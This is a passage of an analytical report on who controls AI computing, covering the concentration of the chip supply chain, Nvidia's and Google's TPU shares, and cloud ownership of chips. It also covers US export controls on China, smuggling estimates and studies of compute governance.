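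The figures for 2026 are less complete. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, and that they had twice the computing capacity of those shipped in the second. The third-quarter chips had half as much capacity as all the TPUs Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

TPU growth is less unusual over a full year. Shipments grew 2.5-fold from the third quarter of 2025, when they came to about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, to the third quarter of 2026. The industry as a whole has grown at the same rate since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by You. If the other designers kept to that trend, Google's share in the third quarter of 2026 was still about a fifth. Nvidia's shipments for that quarter would confirm or refute this estimate.

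### Concentration at each step

Several companies handle a chip before it reaches the designer's customers, and some of them face less competition than Nvidia does. The index for each step below uses the best available share data, and in several rows it is only a lower limit.

| Step | Largest company | Its share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
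| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Nearly all | Close to 10,000 |
| Fabrication at 5 nanometers and below | TSMC | About 90% | 8,100–8,200 |
| Chip design, third quarter of 2025 | Nvidia | 64% | 4,600 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One of three makers | Not published | About 3,300 or more |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Google | About 25% | About 1,150 or more |

The fabrication row uses Epoch AI's estimate that TSMC has 85–95% of the world's capacity for these advanced chips, with 90% as the middle value. The memory index of 3,300 assumes SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have equal shares, and any other split would make it higher. The lower limit for ownership assumes the next four companies hold equal amounts.

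Chip design is the most visible of the concentrated steps, but it is less concentrated than lithography, packaging or fabrication. The spread of custom chips does not weaken TSMC or ASML, because those chips also depend on both companies.

The index measures market shares, not scarcity. Memory has a lower index than packaging, yet it became the tighter constraint during 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. By then, according to Epoch AI, the four largest Western designers were using 80–85% of that capacity, down from nearly all a year earlier. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory kept climbing. The three memory suppliers could not expand quickly enough, so they had more influence than TSMC over how many chips the industry made.

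### Custom chips and the companies behind them

Large buyers can avoid a wide margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. An Ironwood TPU costs Google about $12,000, of which about $7,000 is Broadcom's gross profit. Amazon pays less to its outside partners, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. These chips differ in speed and memory, so the prices can't be used to rank them by value, but they do indicate how much of each purchase goes to another company's margin.

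Google used to keep its TPUs or rent them out through its cloud. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google delivered the first TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. The revenue was small, though Google expects more in 2027, and it did not name the buyers. Google still keeps most TPUs for itself. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that "our first priority is making sure we are allocating what we need" for Google's own frontier models.

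Demand for TPUs from outside Google grew much larger in October 2026, at least in announced plans and contracts. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing, made public the same week, listed about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs. Parekh puts the part tied to TPUs at about $400 billion.

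Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would take 45 years to spend the $800 billion in its contracts, so the contracts depend on enormous growth in its revenue or in its investors' willingness to fund it. Shipments are much better evidence than the contracts of where the chips will end up.

Anthropic has also become the main reason for Amazon's success with Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, a group of data centers Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, which would be more than two-thirds of Amazon's total. Anthropic also has an agreement to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Amazon's chip program is vulnerable if Anthropic leaves, and having two suppliers gives Anthropic bargaining power with both.

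Broadcom gains from nearly all of these programs. It handles the physical design of the TPU and places the orders with TSMC, and it does similar work for Meta. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help develop. A laboratory that moves from Nvidia to its own chip therefore often replaces one supplier with another. Broadcom has lower margins than Nvidia and no software like CUDA to keep customers from leaving. But few companies know how to bring a large AI chip into production, and a customer that left would lose time in a market where new chips become outdated quickly.

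AMD sells its GPUs to anyone, as Nvidia does, and has won commitments of 6 gigawatts each from OpenAI and Meta.

Nvidia has responded partly by absorbing much of a rival, Groq. It took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder and much of its team, though Groq remained a separate company. Epoch AI describes Groq as "quasi-acquired". Groq had told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, far less than 1% of Nvidia's, so its sales were no threat. The deal gave Nvidia technology for answering a single user quickly, which it now sells itself.

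The startups that remain are small. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in AI research papers. Startups' chips have very few mentions compared with Nvidia's, with 242 for Cerebras and 52 for SambaNova. The chip company's own staff often co-write the papers that mention a startup's chips.

### Designing, owning and deciding what runs

A company can design a chip without owning it and own it without choosing what it computes. The table gives five arrangements.

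| Computing capacity | Designer | Owner | Decides what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs that train Gemini | Google, with Broadcom | Google | Google DeepMind |
| Project Rainier | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Microsoft data centers rented to OpenAI | Mostly Nvidia | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| SpaceX data centers | Mostly Nvidia | SpaceX | SpaceX's own AI laboratory, plus Anthropic and Google as tenants |
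| Huawei Ascend clusters | Huawei | Chinese companies | Mostly the same companies |

The chip designer controls the price, which customers get scarce chips first, and the software that makes some models easier to run than others. It loses most of that control once it sells the chip. The owner decides whom to rent to and on what terms, can refuse to renew a contract, and could physically switch the machines off. The user decides which models to train, how to test them and whether to release them.

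Nvidia has the most influence over chip design, but the five largest American cloud and internet companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, with almost 4 million of those coming from TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total.

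These five companies are also Nvidia's most important customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%. Losing one of them would hurt Nvidia, so they have bargaining power that smaller buyers lack. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips in bulk even though they design competing chips, probably because many of their cloud customers still ask for GPUs.

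Ownership can be less clear than these totals suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors hold part of some data centers through joint ventures, and that a company may pledge a data center as security for a loan. If the owner ran into financial trouble, a lender or investor could gain some influence over the chips.

The laboratories that build the most advanced models own little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the capacity in use at the end of 2025:

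| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | SpaceX |

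The total is about 6.1 million, or 31% of the world's roughly 20 million. The rest of the world's capacity runs things like recommendation systems, search features and other companies' cloud workloads. Google DeepMind probably uses less than a third of what Google owns. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects the share of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow quickly over the next few years.

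Anthropic and OpenAI therefore depend on competitors. Google designs the TPUs, owns most of them, decides how many to sell or rent, and trains models that compete with those of the companies that rent them. Pichai's statement about priorities suggests that outside customers would wait longest in a shortage, though it gives no reason to think that Google would break a contract. A laboratory can reduce this risk by renting from several owners, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do, or by buying chips outright, as Anthropic planned to do with TPUs in 2026.

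### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities have mostly looked at Nvidia's power as a chip designer. France's authority warned in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI that the industry had become dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software, and it raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that buy its chips. News organizations reported the same year that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought from its rivals. China's market regulator opened a case in December 2024 about Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law and said it would investigate further.

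The Chinese case is weak evidence of how Nvidia treats its customers because it is hard to separate from the dispute between the American and Chinese governments over chip exports. The French and American concerns are more relevant. They involve CUDA, the allocation of scarce chips and investments in buyers, all of which could keep customers from leaving even when a rival chip is cheaper.

Since those inquiries began, Google has started selling TPUs to outside customers, and TorchTPU makes it easier to move code off Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can argue that its customers have real alternatives. A regulator could answer that Nvidia's share of new capacity barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and that its arrangement with Groq removed an independent rival without a formal takeover. Licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff can have much the same effect as a merger while attracting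 less scrutiny from merger authorities.

An inquiry limited to Nvidia's position in chip design would also miss the harm that cloud companies could cause through their ownership of computing. For example, Google could give its own laboratory TPUs that it denied to Anthropic, or Amazon could change the terms of Project Rainier.

### Less Nvidia or more power for the clouds

Data through 2025 suggest that custom chips are moving control of AI computing to a few cloud companies more than they are ending Nvidia's dominance. Nvidia's share of new capacity was 63% in the third quarter of 2024 and 64% a year later, while the five largest cloud and internet companies increased their share of ownership by eight percentage points. Custom chips contributed directly to that increase, since TPUs make up four-fifths of Google's capacity.

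Some evidence from 2026 suggests that ownership is becoming less concentrated. Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending in January, growth came mainly from customers outside the top five, and the top five's share of its data center revenue slipped to slightly over 50%. SpaceX owns large data centers and rents out part of them, which gives laboratories another source of computing. Whether Google's move into chip sales spreads control depends on who ends up with the chips. If Google had sold Anthropic a fifth of the capacity it owned at the end of 2025, Google would hold 20% of the world total instead of 25%, and Anthropic would hold 5%. The ownership index would fall by about 200 points, but the design index would not change.

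The 2026 contracts suggest that Google will become a stronger rival to Nvidia, but a market with two strong designers would still be concentrated. If Nvidia fell to 50% of new capacity, Google rose to 35% and three others had 5% each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 3,800, compared with 4,600 in 2025. Prices would probably fall, but a new laboratory would still have to deal with either Nvidia or Google, and Google would also be a direct competitor.

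So far, cloud companies have gained control over AI computing, but Nvidia remains dominant. The clearest sign that Nvidia was losing its dominance would be a fall in its share of new capacity over several quarters, combined with Google selling TPUs to customers instead of renting them out.

### Computing power and capability

A company's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how good its models are. Microsoft and Amazon own far more computing capacity than OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet Epoch AI considers their internal laboratories much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Microsoft and Amazon earn money from frontier models mainly by renting computing capacity to other developers.

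A laboratory's research capacity also depends on how much of its computing goes to serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic estimates that serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. With equal capacity, a laboratory that divided its computing as Anthropic did would have roughly a third more for research than one that divided it as OpenAI did. A sudden rise in users could also shrink a laboratory's research capacity even if its chip count stayed the same.

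H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, so they leave out memory limits and software. The count also includes chips upon delivery, which may be weeks or months before they are in use.

Market data rarely connect particular chips to particular models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* finds that few developers say which chips they trained on. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether an ability came from a particular kind of hardware, or whether laboratories with TPUs make different discoveries from those with GPUs.

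Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 1 million, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. No single Chinese company has that many, because the total is divided among many companies. But a 5% share is more than enough to train a capable model, and it mainly limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve.

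## Export controls as a test of chips as a chokepoint

One reason Chinese companies own so few of the world's AI chips is that US law restricts what they can buy. The restrictions began in October 2022 and are the nearest thing to an experiment on the chokepoint claim. If control over a few suppliers lets a government steer AI development, Chinese models should now lag further behind American ones than they would have without the restrictions. The experiment is messy because the US has changed the rules almost every year, China has added restrictions of its own, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if its companies had been free to buy chips.

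### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive exports need a license. In late August 2022, it notified Nvidia and AMD that some chip shipments to China would need one, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. A general rule followed in October. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says the rule was meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. The rule created a category for advanced chips, 3A090, and a presumption that officials would refuse licenses to sell them to China.

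The October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and added "foreign direct product" provisions, which apply US law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. These provisions let BIS control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Banning only shipments from the United States would have had little effect, because hardly any advanced accelerators were made there.

| Date | Change |
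|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the definition of an advanced chip and covers more countries |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rule, now needs a license |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
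| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Officials start to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale need a license |

The United States attached many conditions when it loosened its export controls in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that China will get at most half as much of a product's computing capacity as US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely.

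Few chips have gone to China under this policy. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. The small volume could be due to the American conditions, Chinese reluctance or both.

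BIS tightened the rules again in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the new rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. As of December 2026, a Chinese company can legally buy an H200-class chip if the US and Chinese governments both allow it. It cannot expect to get a license for Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips, or to rent large numbers of them abroad without a license.

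### How a rule decides that a chip is advanced

BIS needs a definition that a customs officer can apply to any chip, including those that nobody has designed yet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

$$\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bits per number}$$

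$$\text{performance density}=\frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in square millimeters}}$$

Multiplying by the number of bits lets BIS compare chips that work at different precisions. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

BIS does not count the gain from skipping zeros, so Nvidia's H100 has a speed of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a TPP of about 16,000. The H100's area is 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 19.7. The 2023 rule set these limits for data center chips:

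| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H100 is far above the upper limits, so license applications to sell it to Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial. For a chip in the lower tier, the seller could notify BIS and ship after 25 days if the agency did not object.

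BIS added density because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips into something as powerful as a large one. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into quarters, each piece would have had a TPP of 4,000, below the main limit, but its density of 19.7 would still have put it under the rule. Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into at least 11 pieces to get the TPP of each below 1,600, and connecting that many chips reduces speed and uses more energy. The formula also counts only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

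### Chips redesigned to fit the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with a slower link. BIS concluded in 2023 that chips outside its limits could train AI models almost as well as those it controlled. According to the National Law Review, it dropped the link test, which brought the H800 under the export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20. The table gives figures calculated from the chips' specifications.

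| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 19.7 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 16,000 | 19.7 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 16,000 | 19.7 | 900 | 4.8 |
| B200 | About 40,000 | Over 20 | 1,800 | 8.0 |

The H20 fits just under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins, and its density is below the 3.2 that would have restricted it anyway. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip generates text for one user, so a server with eight H20s could produce up to about 1,520 tokens per second from GLM-5 in 4-bit form, compared with about 1,280 for eight H100s. The H20 was therefore better than the H100 for one of the most common uses of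 AI, although the rule treated it as much weaker.

This makes it hard to say how much computing power the controls kept from China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 purchases before the April 2025 restriction at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents of arithmetic capacity. Since each H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic capacity, that implies about 1.5 million chips, and their combined memory bandwidth would match that of about 1.75 million H100s. China therefore got eight times as much capacity measured by memory bandwidth as by arithmetic, and the bandwidth figure is closer to the truth for serving users with long conversations.

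In April 2025 the government changed its test for restricting chip exports. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue.

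Under the January 2026 policy, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its arithmetic performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the limits are only slightly above the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The policy also discourages chips designed only for China. Exports can't exceed half of a product's US sales, so a chip with no American customers couldn't be exported under the policy.

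The definition's bandwidth limit counts only DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM, and leaves out memory on the chip itself. Nvidia's Groq 3 reads its on-chip memory at 150 terabytes per second, 23 times the limit, but the bandwidth test would not stop its sale. Officials could still refuse a license.

The other gap is precision. A TPP of 2,400 allows 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 4-bit ones. If a model runs nearly as well in 4 bits, a designer can double a chip's useful work without changing its TPP. Any fixed threshold has this problem, because engineers keep finding ways to improve what the rule does not measure.

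### Huawei's separate supply chain

The controls can only work as a chokepoint if China can't replace the chips it loses. Its main attempt to replace them is Huawei's Ascend accelerators. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, doesn't have ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes with older equipment. This raises the cost and the number of defective chips.

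One estimate puts Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips and another at about 800,000. Part of the gap may come from dies that TSMC made for intermediaries before regulators noticed. Even on the higher estimate, Nvidia shipped about 16 times as much computing capacity as Huawei in the third quarter of 2025.

HBM seems to limit Huawei's output more than logic dies do. Chinese companies had almost no domestic supply of it in 2025, and BIS controls exports of the memory itself. Huawei can use stocks of foreign HBM for a while, but more dies don't help without memory to package with them. Some forecasters expect CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce much more HBM in 2027 and 2028.

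The quality gap is also large. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which joins two dies in one package, is roughly comparable to Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack but drew nearly four times the power. China can probably supply the electricity, but supplying 384 scarce chips for each system is harder.

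Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies software as another obstacle, describing the tools for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, and to use Chinese chips at extra cost when they can't get Western ones.

### The smuggling estimate

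Epoch AI estimates that smugglers physically brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range matters because China acquired only about 1.2 million by legal purchase or domestic production.

| Estimate | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
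| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

Epoch AI estimated these figures in two ways. One method starts with indictments and press investigations, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. Epoch AI then assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and adjusts down for false allegations and chips that never reached China. The median estimate is about 530,000.

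The weak point is the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Before deductions, the 282,000 chips would imply a total of about 2.8 million at a 10% rate and 350,000 at 80%. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of a server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of equipment, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China. The other comes from press reports that a Southeast Asian cloud company imported many more chips than Nvidia found in its data centers. Neither set of allegations has been through a trial.

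The other method estimates sales inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and sellers advertise openly. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, gives roughly 120,000 chips for the year. The method's median for the whole period is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. This is similar to the first method's median, which is some reassurance.

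This is limited reassurance because both methods draw on some of the same press reports. Trade records are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, but a gap this large is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

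The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and concluded that smuggling on this scale significantly undermines the controls (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). But the smuggling is also evidence that the controls matter. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times their normal price, which buyers would hardly pay if Huawei's chips were a good substitute.

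### Which chips Chinese models use

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented Chinese model among the few leading models whose training chips are public. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. That is about 0.1% of the estimated total number of AI chips in China at the end of 2025. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it suggests that a national chip shortage need not prevent a particular training run.

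Huawei has reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. This shows that large-scale training on Chinese hardware is possible, at least for the company that makes the chips and writes their software. Other developers have found it harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems, while still using Huawei's for inference.

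Inference is easier to move to a new chip than training because a developer needs only a trained model and a small set of well-tuned kernels. Huawei's researchers have described serving DeepSeek-R1 on their 384-chip system. If Chinese companies use Ascend chips to answer users, they can save their Nvidia chips for training. Even chips that are poor for training can therefore help Chinese developers keep up.

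### A three-month gap and its causes

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores. On December 3, 2026, he found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American model with downloadable weights was about six months behind. The comparison excludes unreleased models, and benchmark scores do not measure how many users a company can afford to serve.

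By a rough calculation, the controls would have set China back by about ten months if a model's quality depended only on computing power. Before the controls, China accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. Had Chinese companies kept a fifth of the world's AI computing, they would have owned about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about twice the 1.9 million in Epoch AI's median case. World capacity doubles about every nine months, so a gap of this size equals about ten months of growth.

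Three months is much less than ten, but the two numbers measure different things. Raschka measured the distance between Chinese and American models, while the ten months is the distance between China's actual computing power and what it might have had. Without the controls, Chinese models might have matched or passed American ones, or they might have been three months behind anyway. Several other influences also make the effect of the controls hard to isolate:

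- **Stockpiles.** Chinese companies could buy H800s for about a year and H20s for more than a year, and a chip stays useful for several years. BIS gave stockpiling as a reason for not delaying the 2022 rule by six months.
- **Overseas cloud services.** A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Epoch AI's figures leave this capacity out.
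- **Distillation**, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.
- **Better algorithms.** Mixture-of-experts models and shorter number formats reduce the computing needed for a given quality. Scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong reason to find such savings, and published ones help American developers too.

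Distillation is the hardest of these to reconcile with the claim that chips are a chokepoint. An American laboratory pays for the chips to train the stronger model, and a Chinese company can then get some of the benefit by training on that model's text outputs. Chip controls can limit how many users the Chinese company serves, but they can't stop this transfer. But a company that depends on distillation has to wait for someone else's model, which makes it hard to take the lead.

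The November 2026 rule reduces one of the influences. It puts much more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That limit equals 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among them.

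This goes further than the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published in May, which confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a license to buy advanced chips even outside China. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a license. Chinese developers could therefore train the models behind the December 2026 benchmark scores partly on rented foreign chips.

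### Delay or self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls argue that the effect comes late but grows. Chinese developers trained their current models on chips from before the rules tightened, legal H20s, smuggled chips and rented ones. Each of these sources is shrinking or could shrink, while American companies keep adding newer chips. If China's capacity grew by 50% a year from 1.9 million H100-equivalents and the world's kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 20 million, China's share would fall from about 9% to about 3% in two years. AI agents make the shortage worse because they use far more computing per customer than chatbots do.

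The argument depends on the growth rate that example assumes for China. Critics of the controls think they will make Chinese production grow much faster. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win, and the extra sales spread its design costs over more chips. Developers who move to Ascend also help fix its software, and CUDA does little to keep customers who can't buy the chips it runs on. Nvidia, for its part, loses revenue that would have paid for its next generation of chips. China restricted H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again, which suggests that its government sees some advantage in going without them.

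The argument has two weaknesses. First, China wanted its own chips long before October 2022, so the controls can't be responsible for all of its progress. Second, the controls on equipment hinder self-sufficiency, even if the controls on chips encourage it. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but a ban on advanced lithography machines and HBM limits how many Huawei can make. Selling China more H200s would reduce demand for Huawei's Ascend chips without easing the limits on supply, so a government could in principle loosen the controls on chips and keep those on equipment. The January 2026 policy comes close to that combination, but too few H200s have reached China to test it properly.

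Production data should eventually favor one side. If Huawei's output stays under a million H100-class chips a year through 2028 and smuggled Nvidia chips still sell at a large premium, the controls will have held China back in hardware. If CXMT's memory ends the shortage and Chinese companies choose Ascend chips when they could legally buy H200s at a similar price, the controls will have delayed China by a few years and helped create a competitor. The gap between American and Chinese models is a less reliable test, because distillation and better algorithms can keep it small in either case.

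## Studies of governing AI through its chips

Export controls determine which countries can buy advanced chips. Governments could also use chips to find out who is training the most capable models, to give some groups more computing power, and to stop projects that break the law. Researchers call this approach compute governance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. No government has tried most of the tools they discuss, so the evidence is mainly feasibility studies, draft laws and a few early products.

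### Why chips are easier to govern than algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to make a model. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and nobody else can use a chip while one person is using its full capacity.

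Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make computing power a good target for regulation. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. They also rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on these properties.

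| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the gap between chips and algorithms is hard to dispute.

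Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties in three ways. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI, for instance through a register of chips. Allocation means changing who gets computing power, such as by subsidizing research on defenses against AI misuse. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule, for example by cutting off a developer's access to chips. The researchers disagree about which of these tools would be desirable.

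These studies also explain why a government might regulate the training of AI models as well as their use. One copy of a model runs on few chips, and thieves can steal copies, so regulators could never find every user. Training is harder to hide. The computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Spending on the largest training runs therefore had to grow about threefold a year, which leaves few developers for a regulator to watch.

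### How much depends on specialized chips

Like AI chips, CPUs are physical objects that inspectors can count and owners can lock away. Specialization matters for governance because it separates the machines that can train advanced AI from other computers.

If CPUs trained models nearly as well as accelerators do, a large training run would still use a lot of electricity, but its data center would look like any other. Even now, satellite images often can't show whether a data center is used for AI, since Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware. Denying a developer the means to train models would require keeping ordinary servers from it, and measuring the world's AI capacity would require counting nearly every server in use.

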